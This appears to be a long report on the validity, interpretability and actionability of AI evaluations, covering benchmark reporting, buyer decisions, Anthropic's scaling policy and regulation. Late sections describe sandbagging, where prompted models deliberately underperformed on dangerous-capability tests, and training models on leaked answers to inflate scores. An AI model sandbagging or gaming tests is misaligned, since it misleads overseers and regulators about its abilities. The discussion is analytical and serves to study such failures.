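The online tool covers only the items that evaluators are likely to publish. It draws on existing databases of benchmarks, test runs and models, and presents the information differently to researchers and people who work on policy. It attaches four kinds of warning to each result. Reuel and colleagues applied it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

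| Warning | What it concerns | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Missing settings, such as temperature or the prompt | 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting |
| Completeness | How much of the documentation exists | The median benchmark had 10.7% of it |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the score | 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark had scores from only one party |
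| Comparability | Differences between setups or between sources | Where several organisations had reported, 51.9% of the groups of scores differed by more than a 5% threshold |

Developers disclosed less than outsiders did. Where both reported the same result, outsiders disclosed 16.6% of the settings and developers disclosed none.

Some of these figures probably make reporting look worse than it is. A report that omitted only one basic setting still counts towards the 96.5%. The tool also relies on its source databases, so it might count a temperature as missing if the developer mentioned it only in an appendix. The 51.9% comes from the few cases in which more than one organisation had published a score, and these cases may not be typical.

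That last figure is still worrying for anyone who compares scores from different sources. Two organisations can get different scores for good reasons, such as different prompts or tools, but a reader who doesn't know the settings can't tell whether they explain the difference or whether someone made an error. The other 98.2% of pairs have no second score, so readers can't see a discrepancy that might point to a problem.

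*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), an earlier project with the same lead researcher, assessed 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria. Several criteria cover information that a score such as "87%" leaves out: the floor and ceiling of the metric, the scores for random answers and for humans, and an explanation of how people should and shouldn't interpret the result. At least two reviewers scored each benchmark, giving 15 points for meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for only mentioning it and 0 for ignoring it. *BetterBench* treats an average of 10 as reasonably good.

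The quality of the benchmarks varied widely in 2024. Most didn't report whether differences between models were statistically significant, and most didn't make their results easy to replicate.

A grade of this kind is itself a composite and can hide the gaps that matter most to a reader. *BetterBench* has 14 criteria for a benchmark's design. A benchmark that fully met eleven of them but gave no floor and ceiling, no human score and no random score would average 11.8 points. It would count as reasonably well designed, though readers would have nothing to compare its scores with.

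### What evaluators should share

Official guidance on reporting is recent and mostly voluntary. On 30 January 2026, NIST released AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft is mainly for technical staff, but NIST also asked for comments from people who only read evaluation reports, such as business managers and procurement specialists.

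An international network of government AI institutes has put more emphasis on non-specialist readers. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists their points of agreement, including that non-specialists should be able to understand a report's main findings, and that evaluators should describe each test separately and state the uncertainties in any claim about real-world effects. They had not agreed on how flexible a standard report template should be, or on how much information evaluators should share.

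ISED's guidance is the network's attempt to answer the question about sharing. It asks evaluators to disclose, at a minimum:

- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it is meant to represent
- the method, including the metric and the reasons for choosing it
- the exact model or system, with its version and settings
- the uncertainty in the results and the limits on how far they apply
- any conflicts of interest

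Readers can easily overlook the kind of use a result applies to. A test in which a model refuses 95 out of 100 harmful requests may represent an ordinary user who asks once, but it doesn't represent a criminal who rewords the same request hundreds of times until the model complies. Readers and the people who ran the test may both call the 95% a measure of safety, even though it applies only to the ordinary user.

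ISED also lists what evaluators should withhold. Publishing questions about weapons could help someone build one, and publishing successful ways around a model's safeguards would give attackers instructions. Publishing a whole test set risks contamination. In such cases, the guidance recommends describing how the evaluators made and checked the data, perhaps with invented examples, and giving sensitive details only to the developer or to trusted government bodies. The public then has to take part of the result on trust, so it is more important to know who ran the test and who paid for it.

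### Measuring whether readers understand

The easiest way to measure interpretability is to count how many checklist items a report covers, as Evaluation Cards and *BetterBench* do. But an item counts the same whether the report explains it clearly or obscurely.

A harder test is to have another evaluator run the benchmark using only the report. If the original score was 87% and the second evaluator gets 86%, the report probably included everything important. If they get 71%, something that affects the score is missing or wrong. This test shows whether a specialist can follow the method, but a hospital manager might still misunderstand the result.

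To find out what readers conclude from a result, researchers have to ask them. In the interviews for Evaluation Cards, researchers asked people which information they needed for their work, which helps in designing a report but doesn't test comprehension. To test that, researchers could show people a result and ask which of several statements follow from it. For a two-hour time horizon, one false statement would be that the system can work unsupervised for two hours. A true one would be that it is more likely to fail than to succeed on an eight-hour task from the same set. If researchers gave different versions of the report to randomly chosen groups, they could see which version people understood best.

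Readers must be asked about true statements as well as false ones, because a report can also make them too sceptical. Suppose that 80% of the people who see only the headline figure accept the true statements and 70% accept the false ones. In another group, who see the same figure with a page of warnings, the shares are 40% and 30%. A researcher who had asked only about the false statements would conclude that the warnings worked. But the gap between the two shares is 10 points in both groups, so the warnings made people more sceptical of all the statements without helping them to tell true from false.

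Readers can misinterpret even a well-documented result, as METR's time horizon shows. METR publishes its data and code, from which Nguyen and Fithian reproduced its chart, and its website addresses the most common misunderstandings. Yet Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that people often misinterpreted the chart because its measures are complex. Even specialists can describe it imprecisely. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the fitting method correctly, but also describes a model's result as based on "the longest task that the model can complete". Someone who read only that sentence would expect a model with a two-hour horizon to complete two-hour tasks, but it fails about half of them.

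## Actionability: when a result should change a decision

A reader can understand a result and still have no use for it. Suppose a hospital has just signed a three-year contract for a medical chatbot. If a rival product scores five points higher, that result can't change which chatbot the hospital uses, but it could change which one another hospital chooses next month.

Whether a result is actionable therefore depends on who is deciding, what options they have and when they must decide. Nurses at the first hospital have no say over the contract, but they decide which of the chatbot's answers to check. A list of the questions it tends to get wrong is actionable for them, though it comes too late for the manager who signed the contract.

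### What a result is worth

Decision theory has a measure of how much a result helps someone choose:

Value of information = expected payoff when choosing after the result − expected payoff when choosing without it

An expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by how likely each one is.

Suppose a company thinks an AI tool has a 50% chance of working in its offices. Adopting the tool would gain the company $100,000 if it works and lose it $80,000 if it doesn't. Turning it down would gain and lose nothing. The expected value of adopting it is 0.5 × $100,000 − 0.5 × $80,000 = $10,000, so without further evidence the company should adopt it.

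Now suppose the company can first run a test that 80% of working tools pass, along with 30% of tools that don't work.

| Test result | Tool works | Tool doesn't work | Expected payoff from adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 40% | 15% | 0.40 × 100 − 0.15 × 80 = 28 |
| Fail | 10% | 35% | 0.10 × 100 − 0.35 × 80 = −18 |

The company should adopt after a pass and decline after a fail, which raises its expected payoff from 10 to 28. The test is therefore worth 18, and the company shouldn't spend more than that on fees and staff time. Even a perfectly accurate test would be worth only 40, because the company would gain 100 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an expected payoff of 50.

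A second, much easier test passes 95% of working tools but also 90% of the others. Adopting only after a pass is worth 0.475 × 100 − 0.45 × 80 = 11.5, so this test is worth just 1.5. Saturation reduces a benchmark's value in the same way. When nearly every product a buyer might choose gets a high score, as has happened with coding benchmarks, the score can hardly affect the choice.

Whether a result should change a decision depends as much on the stakes as on the test. If failure costs only 20, adopting the tool without testing it is worth 40. A tool that fails the first test still has a 22% chance of working (10 ÷ 45), which is enough to justify adopting it when failure costs so little. The company would adopt the tool whatever the result, so the test has no value for this decision.

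| Loss if the tool doesn't work | Best payoff without the test | Payoff with the first test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 80 | 10 | 28 | 18 |
| 100 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 200 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the loss is 300, the company rejects the tool even if it passes. Adopting the tool is worthwhile when the chance that it works exceeds loss ÷ (loss + gain). This break-even point is 17% for a loss of 20, 44% for a loss of 80 and 75% for a loss of 300. The first test moves the chance from 50% to either 22% or 73%, so it can change the decision only if the break-even point lies between the two. Because buyers' break-even points differ, a developer can't truthfully call a benchmark actionable for buyers in general.

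Delay also reduces a test's value. Suppose the tool will be obsolete in a year and its gains or losses build up evenly until then. A three-month test leaves nine months of use, so waiting for the result is worth 0.75 × 28 = 21, and the value of the test falls from 18 to 11. If the test takes eight months, waiting is worth only 9.3, and the company does better to adopt the tool without testing it. A contract that allows cancellation would help, because the company could use the tool while testing it.

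Buyers seldom know how many bad tools would pass a given benchmark, because few evaluators compare scores with later outcomes. But even without those figures, a buyer can roughly judge whether a test is worth running by asking beforehand which result would change the decision. If no plausible result would, the buyer can skip the test.

### Researchers, product teams and policymakers

In *More than Marketing*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) studied how people use benchmarks at work. In September 2024 they interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks or decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight on products (including a nurse and a venture capitalist) and three in policy.

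All 19 used benchmarks to compare models, but the groups differed in what they would do next. For researchers, a higher score was often enough to act on. One team lead said that a paper whose method doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published, so the score is highly actionable for a researcher deciding whether to submit.

People who worked on products wanted more evidence than benchmarks provided. A software developer had seen colleagues make minor code changes because of a benchmark, but never decide whether to launch based on one. A research scientist who built safety benchmarks said he got very nervous when people proposed launching a model based on one, because nobody can know how people will use the model. Some product teams built their own tests. One chief technology officer had found no benchmark for the kind of data his customers cared about, so his company judged the system's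 output by hand.

The policy staff had a different difficulty. One explained that a policy needs evidence of what a model can do in absolute terms, while benchmarks mostly show which model is better. If a new model answers five more chemistry questions per hundred correctly than the last one, a minister still doesn't know whether either model could help someone make a weapon.

Hardy and colleagues also found that low scores influenced decisions more than high ones, which rarely led to a model's release. When a score dropped, engineers looked for a mistake, and one research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project.

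The easy test in the earlier example shows why this can be sensible. Before the test, the tool has a 50% chance of working. A pass raises that only to 51%, because nearly everything passes, while a fail lowers it to 33%. The break-even point is 44%, so only a fail changes what the company should do. An easy benchmark can therefore be reasonable for rejecting products even when it is nearly useless for choosing among those that pass.

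These interviews can't establish how often people trust or ignore a score, but they are better evidence of the reasons people give for doing so. Hardy and colleagues found participants through their professional networks, social media and recommendations from other participants, and nearly all of them were men. Only three worked in policy, which is very few to represent that field.

### What company buyers report

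Larger surveys cover companies that buy AI. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers (CIOs) as finding that external benchmark scores have become a routine part of choosing a model. The original source appears to be *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which also draws on conversations with more than two dozen buyers. It describes a more limited role for the scores, with companies increasingly using public rankings such as LM Arena as a first filter, then relying on their own tests, trials and employees' opinions. It gives no figure for how many companies did so.

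The same survey shows how a score can matter less to buyers as products improve. One buyer said that "for most tasks, all the models perform well enough now," so price had become much more important. Switching had also become harder, because companies had written long instructions for agents built on one model and would have to rewrite and retest them for another. If switching costs 60 and a better model would bring in 40, the change isn't justified, even if the benchmark is perfectly valid.

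Wang and colleagues work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, as The Decoder points out. The firm has an interest in portraying companies as keen and careful buyers of AI.

A survey from July 2026 found buyers struggling to compare products. Salivio (2026), in *Enterprise AI buyers increase spending but demand proof*, reports the answers of 450 people responsible for buying technology in the UK, the US, France and Germany. Of these, 78% said many AI companies make claims that are hard to verify or compare. When that happened, 46% said the decision took longer, 37% said larger or more established suppliers benefited, and 16% said their organisation abandoned the purchase. The buyers also chose what would raise their confidence in a supplier:

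| Kind of evidence | Share of buyers |
|---|---|
| A clear explanation of how the product works | 46% |
| Case studies with measured outcomes | 41% |
| Proof of real use at scale | 40% |
| Technical benchmarks | 37% |
| Independent validation | 36% |

The five shares are fairly close, so their order means little. The Hoffman Agency, a communications firm, carried out the survey and presented the results as lessons for marketers. Evidence that raises a buyer's confidence also may not improve the buyer's decision. For instance, a supplier chooses which case studies to publish and is unlikely to include its failures.

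More than 60% of business buyers, not only those buying AI, report purchasing some form of trial, according to Forrester's *The State Of Business Buying*. But trials take time. In another survey, reported in a Fortune (2026) article by an investor, a third of buyers said their main obstacle was a lack of capacity to research and test new tools. Checking a published benchmark takes such a buyer almost no time or money, so it may be worth doing even if the benchmark's value is as low as 1.5.

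All these surveys rely on what buyers say about themselves. To measure actionability directly, researchers could show a benchmark result to a random half of a group of buyers, then compare what the two halves chose and how well the products worked a year later. They would need both comparisons because a result that changed many choices without leaving buyers better off would be influential but not actionable.

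### Deciding in advance what a result will trigger

A developer that tests its own model for dangerous abilities has a strong incentive to explain away a bad result, especially just before a launch. One remedy is for the developer to commit, before running the test, to what it will do if the result is bad.

Anthropic adopted such commitments in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) describes them as "if-then" commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, for example by knowing enough biology to help someone create a dangerous weapon, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic also committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted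 broadly similar frameworks within months.

A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if it could show that the model's abilities were far enough from the thresholds for the existing safeguards to be appropriate. A model close to a threshold didn't meet this condition. Otherwise, the company had to have the stricter safeguards running and have checked that it didn't need even stronger ones.

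Governments can write such rules into law. The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones. Article 51 puts a model in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which evaluators may establish with benchmarks, among other methods. The European Commission can also add a model to the category, and must consider criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users.

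The Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so regulators don't have to wait for any of those results. A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes six operations per parameter per token of training text. By that estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters would exceed the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens.

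A developer whose model meets this condition has to notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to show this itself. Once a model is in the category, its developer has to evaluate it, including with adversarial tests. The developer also has to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or attack.

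The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do, since better data or methods can produce a stronger model with less computation. But a developer can estimate the amount before training begins, and two people who know the model's size and training data will get nearly the same answer, which is seldom possible with evaluations of dangerous abilities.

### When a test can't settle the matter

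A commitment can be hard to apply when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 its models were passing most of the biology tests it could run quickly. The company described being in a "zone of ambiguity", where it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high.

The quick tests had saturated, so Anthropic sought harder evidence by supporting an extensive trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish. A developer deciding about its current model may then have only a result about an older one.

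Anthropic introduced the stricter safeguards anyway, but found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for persuading other companies and governments to act. These outcomes are consistent because the two actions impose very different burdens.

Suppose the tests leave the chance of a catastrophe somewhere between 5% and 30%, that the catastrophe would cost 100, and that either of two measures would prevent it. The company's own safeguards cost 1, so they are worthwhile if the chance is above 1%. A pause across the whole industry costs 20, so it is worthwhile only above 20%. The company can act without narrowing the range, while a government considering the pause needs a better test. (All these numbers are invented.)

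Anthropic released the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, partly because of this ambiguity. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The current text puts its table of thresholds and safeguards among the industry recommendations. Anthropic also publishes safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments, and a risk report every three to six months. This approach is more candid about what one company can achieve, but it weakens the connection between a test result and a required response.

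A threshold for the speed of AI research caused a similar difficulty in November 2026. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect that its models' abilities are improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the increase comes from AI's contribution rather than, say, more computing power.

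On 5 November METR published an assessment based on extensive access to Anthropic's private data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's main estimate that abilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The best estimate was almost exactly at the threshold, and the interval extended well to either side of it. Doubt remained even with the additional access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted from the public version was open to several plausible interpretations.

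People who read the evidence reached different conclusions:

- METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.
- Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had crossed it.
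- Anthropic's report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, stated that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
- A day later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the last two statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The words "or expect" in the policy made the second statement possible. They let the company act before the measurements are conclusive, which is useful when measurements lag behind progress, but outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a score.

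On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the aim was for safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The threshold also concerns the pace of development, but the timing alone doesn't show that crossing it caused the pause.

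People who write such rules can reduce this problem by deciding beforehand what happens if the result is unclear. Under the EU's presumption, a model above the threshold is treated as high-impact unless its developer shows otherwise. Anthropic's 2025 rule required stricter safeguards for models that weren't clearly below a threshold.

### Evidence built around an organisation's questions

Most organisations face more ordinary decisions, such as whether a chatbot will save their staff time. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) propose a way to produce evidence for these decisions. They argue that leaders have to reinterpret abstract scores for their own workplaces without knowing where the benefits or risks will appear. Existing field studies are more relevant but tend to be small, and their results are hard to combine because each study collects data differently.

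Their proposal is the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. It starts with a question from an organisation. A transport company might ask which parts of planning routes, handling exceptions and notifying customers it can leave entirely to AI, and which still need a dispatcher. FRAME would then help to write realistic tasks and test the system in two ways:

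1. A large panel of people works through the tasks online, using the AI system as they normally would. They report what they did with its answers, including when they corrected them, worked around them or gave up.
2. A program runs the same tasks through the system without any people involved.

The difference between the two shows how much the users matter. If the program completes 90% of the routing tasks but the panel abandons the system on a third of them, the company learns that its main problem may be how people work with the system, not what the system can do. (These figures are invented, since the proposal contains no trial results.)

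A "metrics hub" would turn the records into six groups of indicators: how much people use the system, how it fits into their tasks, how well it serves different groups, early signs of harm, value to the organisation, and longer-term effects on society. Several correspond directly to a manager's choices. For example, an indicator of the time staff spend correcting the AI's work could lead a manager to limit the tool to certain tasks, which a benchmark average could hardly do.

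Sharing the work also makes financial sense. If a trial costs 100 and is worth 18 to each company, no company should pay for it alone, but it would be worth 180 in total to ten companies with the same question. This depends on their questions being alike, since a trial with dispatchers at one railway may be a poor guide for a parcel service.

FRAME's main difficulty is that it would study people in a simulated workplace. It would not use organisations' internal data, and it would substitute safer tasks for dangerous or sensitive ones. Schwartz and Waters acknowledge that poorly chosen substitutes can mislead. They also hope to automate some of the testing with "digital twins" that imitate users. The Oxford medical trial is a reason for caution about such twins, because its simulated patients barely predicted which cases real people would find hard.

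FRAME hasn't yet shown that its indicators predict what happens in a workplace, or that they help managers make better decisions. The exact formulas for the indicators were also still to come. Schwartz and Waters both work for Civitaas Insights, which manages the forum, though Waters also holds a university post. FRAME offers paid tiers to organisations that want tailored evidence, but according to the white paper, sponsors will have no control over methods or publication. The white paper is best read as a research plan from people with a stake in its success.

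### Duties that US agencies already have

A buyer can act on evidence only if someone collects it, and the contract may prevent that. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) begins with an American law school that nearly bought a licence for an AI platform under terms that forbade any "test or review" of it. The school got the clause removed at the last minute.

A federal agency would have had firmer grounds to object. Ho and colleagues argue that US law already requires agencies to evaluate much of what they do, and that agencies could apply these duties to AI without new legislation.

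| Source of the duty | What it asks of agencies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| White House budget office memos on AI (April 2025) | Test high-impact AI in realistic conditions before use, assess its benefits and risks, monitor it afterwards, and keep the right to test it | A later administration can withdraw them |
| Government Performance and Results Act (1993) | Set goals, choose a balanced set of indicators, and compare results with the goals | Agencies learned to set goals they could easily meet |
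| Evidence Act (2018) | List the questions that matter most and plan studies to answer them | Agencies have wide discretion over what to study, and the Act provided no dedicated funding |
| Procurement rules | Plan tests of major purchases, set quality standards, and have contractors keep proof of meeting them | Agencies sometimes judge large systems by narrow measures of their own choosing |

The Evidence Act comes closest to the idea of actionability, because an agency has to start from a question whose answer would help it improve a programme. So far agencies have made little use of it for AI. The Department of Homeland Security reported 26 AI applications in 2024 that affected people's rights, including facial recognition and the screening of travellers, but its evaluation plan for 2025 doesn't mention AI. Ho and colleagues found that the latest plans of seven other agencies don't mention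 it either. The Department of Veterans Affairs did include a question about AI, but it was about how many people had adopted the technology.

An agency can test a system under the budget office's memos without listing it in this plan, so agencies may be doing tests that the plan doesn't mention. Still, the omission suggests that they aren't treating AI as one of the main things they need to learn about.

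Lack of staff is part of the reason. The Treasury has more than 100,000 employees but fewer than five who work full-time on evaluation. The Department of Labor's plan shrank from 26 projects for 2023–24 to two for 2026.

Colorado tested an AI assistant that helps staff establish the facts in benefits claims, in a trial that Ho and Martin helped to run. The assistant saved no time compared with a control group that worked without it, so an agency hoping to clear a backlog should hesitate. Many organisations would have gone ahead without that comparison, because staff liked the assistant and results improved on past performance. The trial also suggested that the assistant might make different reviewers' decisions more consistent, so an agency that cares more about equal treatment could reasonably adopt it.

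One trial can't show that enforcing these duties would lead agencies to buy better systems or drop bad ones, and Ho and colleagues' wider argument concerns what the law permits and requires. The record of the 1993 Act is discouraging. In 2023, the Social Security Administration aimed to process initial disability claims in an average of 164 days but took 218. It set its 2025 target at 215. Its plan relied on automation to reduce the backlog but included almost nothing about how it would measure the accuracy of the automated work. Congress amended the Act in 2010 so that managers would use performance figures in their decisions. In later surveys, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that managers' use of these figures had changed little.

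## How the three requirements depend on and obstruct one another

The 2010 amendment did little to make US managers use performance figures, which looks like a failure of actionability. If validity were defined broadly enough, this would also be a failure of validity, and three separate requirements would be unnecessary.

### One requirement or three

One can argue that validity includes the other two requirements, because the American testing standards apply it to interpretations of scores for proposed uses. The evidence doesn't support a reader's interpretation if the reader misunderstands the score, and it doesn't support a manager's use of a score that can't improve the decision. Misunderstood and useless results would then both be invalid. Messick's definition of validity leads to the same conclusion because it extends to the actions people base on scores.

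The broad definition of validity covers cases where readers misinterpret the evidence, but not cases where they draw no conclusion from it. Suppose an evaluator tests a medical chatbot carefully and sends a hospital board a report full of terms such as "pass@5". The board can't follow the report and puts it aside. The evaluator's conclusion is well supported and the board hasn't drawn a wrong one, so no interpretation is invalid, but the board still can't use the report.

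The hospital with a three-year contract can't switch chatbots, even though a clear and sound test shows that a rival is better. More evidence that the result is a good basis for choosing a chatbot wouldn't help. When the contract ends, the same result becomes actionable.

A clear result can also lead people to act on a false claim. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. Most of the positive images it had learned from showed a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition, and the program was detecting the drain. A hospital could understand the accuracy figure and buy the program to find untreated patients, the ones it would be most likely to miss. The result would change the hospital's decision for the worse because the claim is false, so it isn't actionable by the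 definition used here.

The dependence is mainly one-way. Except by luck, acting on a claim helps only if the evidence supports it, but evidence can be valid without being understood or useful.

Keeping three terms is useful mainly because different people have to fix the problems. A test designer can try the X-ray program on untreated patients, an editor can rewrite the board's report, and the hospital's managers can negotiate a shorter contract next time. Calling all three results "invalid" would hide who needs to do what. But the boundaries between the terms are partly a matter of choice. Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* instead treats validity as part of interpretability, since readers need to know whether a test measures what it claims to before they can interpret its results. It treats actionability as a separate requirement.

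The broad definition does have the advantage of making it harder for a developer to call a test valid and blame users for everything that follows. The IEEE gives an example from 2018, when the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group, tested Amazon's face recognition service, Rekognition. The ACLU compared photos of every member of Congress with 25,000 police booking photos, and the service wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested. Amazon replied that the ACLU had accepted any match with a similarity of at least 80%, while Amazon recommends at least 99% for policing.

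The ACLU's result is good evidence about the 80% setting. Whether it also supports a claim about police use depends on which setting officers choose, which depends partly on how clearly Amazon explains the choice. The IEEE partly blames Amazon for not stating its guidance prominently. Poor guidance can therefore change which claims about a system are true, and an evaluator who checks only validity may miss this.

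### One number for the public, many for engineers

Improving a result for one reader can make it worse for another. The IEEE divides readers into experts, such as researchers and system designers, and non-experts, such as judges, legislators and crime victims. Experts need fine-grained measures to improve a system, even if nobody else can follow them, while non-experts need to be told simply and directly how well it works.

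The IEEE uses car safety ratings as its example of an answer for non-experts. A buyer can use an accurate rating to choose a safer car, but an engineer who learns that a car has three stars out of five still doesn't know which part to redesign. Eriksson and colleagues quote a similar complaint about AI rankings, that picking the top-ranked model is easy but understanding when and why models fail is much more important.

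An evaluator can publish both kinds of measure, which removes much of the conflict, but someone still has to decide how to combine the details into a summary. If a medical chatbot's rating counts a missed stroke as heavily as a missed cold, publishing the separate figures won't help a patient who reads only the rating. The IEEE therefore wants people other than developers to help choose the measures. It also doubts that developers will produce useful public measures on their own, since they have more reason to produce measures that help their research, and the market does little to encourage public ones.

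Some conflicts between the requirements can't be solved by publishing more. Manheim points out that once engineers have used a test to improve a model, they can't use it to demonstrate the model's ability, because they have trained the model for that test. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* traces the distinction between these two uses to Scriven, who in 1967 separated formative evaluation, which guides improvement during development, from summative evaluation, which judges the finished product. Manheim's other example is an audit with secret questions. Secrecy protects the audit's validity by stopping developers from preparing their models for it, but it also prevents the public from seeing what the auditors asked.

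### Realistic tests are harder to compare

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Benchmarks* proposes testing AI where people already judge one another's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI systems' solutions by the same criteria as the students'. Epoch AI suggests extending this to best-paper awards, law reviews and short-story contests, and expects the results to be messier but more informative than those of ordinary benchmarks.

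Contests judged by professionals would be informative because the judges apply standards that their profession has refined over decades, and a system can't meet those standards by matching a stored answer. But if one system comes second among 50 entries in a story contest and another comes fifth among 500 in a different contest, nobody can tell which writes better. The evaluator also can't rerun either contest when a new version comes out, and can't learn much from a single story about how often the system writes a good one. Evaluators could give every system a few identical tasks alongside each contest, which would provide some basis for comparison but make the test less natural.

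Insisting on easy comparison can also make evidence less useful. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2023 study that compared doctors' stated needs for AI with the existing clinical benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks didn't meet those needs, and none covered the tasks doctors most urgently wanted AI to do. A hospital could therefore have compared many systems quite precisely on tasks its doctors had little wish to give to AI.

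### What happens when people reward a score

When customers, investors or regulators give money or approval based on a score, people have a reason to raise it by the easiest available means. This is Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Making a score more useful for decisions can therefore make it less valid.

Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 and found that much of this pressure is commercial. Companies use high scores to attract customers and investors. By one estimate, OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computation to do well on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. Academic researchers face similar pressure, since a record score is easier to publish than a careful study of a model's weaknesses. Companies and researchers also put less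 effort into whatever the score leaves out. Models that waste energy or show strong biases have topped leaderboards that measured neither energy use nor bias.

The incentive reverses when a high score brings regulation. A developer might then make its model underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. In a 2024 study that Eriksson and colleagues cite, researchers used prompts to make GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus do worse on tests of dangerous abilities but not on tests of harmless ones.

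The review is a good catalogue of problems with benchmarks but a poor guide to how common they are, because it includes only works whose main purpose was to criticise benchmarks, and the reviewers found those works by following citations from well-known critiques.

Leaked answers can spoil a benchmark even when nobody intends to cheat, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Deliberate cheating can distort scores much more. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) trained variants of T5, an older language model, on the public answers to six tests from the HELM collection. The variants beat the top leaderboard score on all six. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the best honest model scored 80.9% and a cheating one scored 95.2%. The experiment shows that this kind of cheating is possible, but it isn't evidence that developers do it.

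Developers may also keep preparing for a test simply because their rivals might. Suppose first place on a leaderboard is worth 10 to the winner, and each point gained by test-specific preparation costs 1. Without preparation, model A would score 70 and model B 65. The contest could go like this:

1. B's developer spends 6, reaches 71 and takes the lead.
2. A's developer spends 2 and reaches 72.
3. B's developer raises its spending to 8, for a score of 73, and A's raises its own to 4, for 74.
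4. B's developer would now have to spend 10 to win a prize worth 10, so it gives up.
5. A's developer no longer needs to prepare and stops, which lets B's take the lead for 6 again.

*Leaderboard Incentives* proves that its model of current benchmarks has no Nash equilibrium, meaning that some developer can always gain by changing only its own strategy. It also proves that, under mild conditions, there is exactly one equilibrium if the benchmark's organisers first give every AI model the same training for the test. Further preparation then gains a developer little, and the AI models rank by their underlying quality. These proofs concern a simplified contest, so they are a reason to try the method but not evidence of how companies would respond to it.

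### Rankings that hold when scores don't

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts most of the criticism but thinks benchmarks can still do one thing reliably, which is rank models. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), he acknowledges gaming, overfitting and poor transfer to the real world. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning." According to statistical theory, researchers should have kept their test sets hidden, but they put them online and competed on them for years, and the field still made enormous progress.

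In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' article *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt explains that scores change from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, but the order of the models largely stays the same. A researcher choosing between two designs may need to know only the order.

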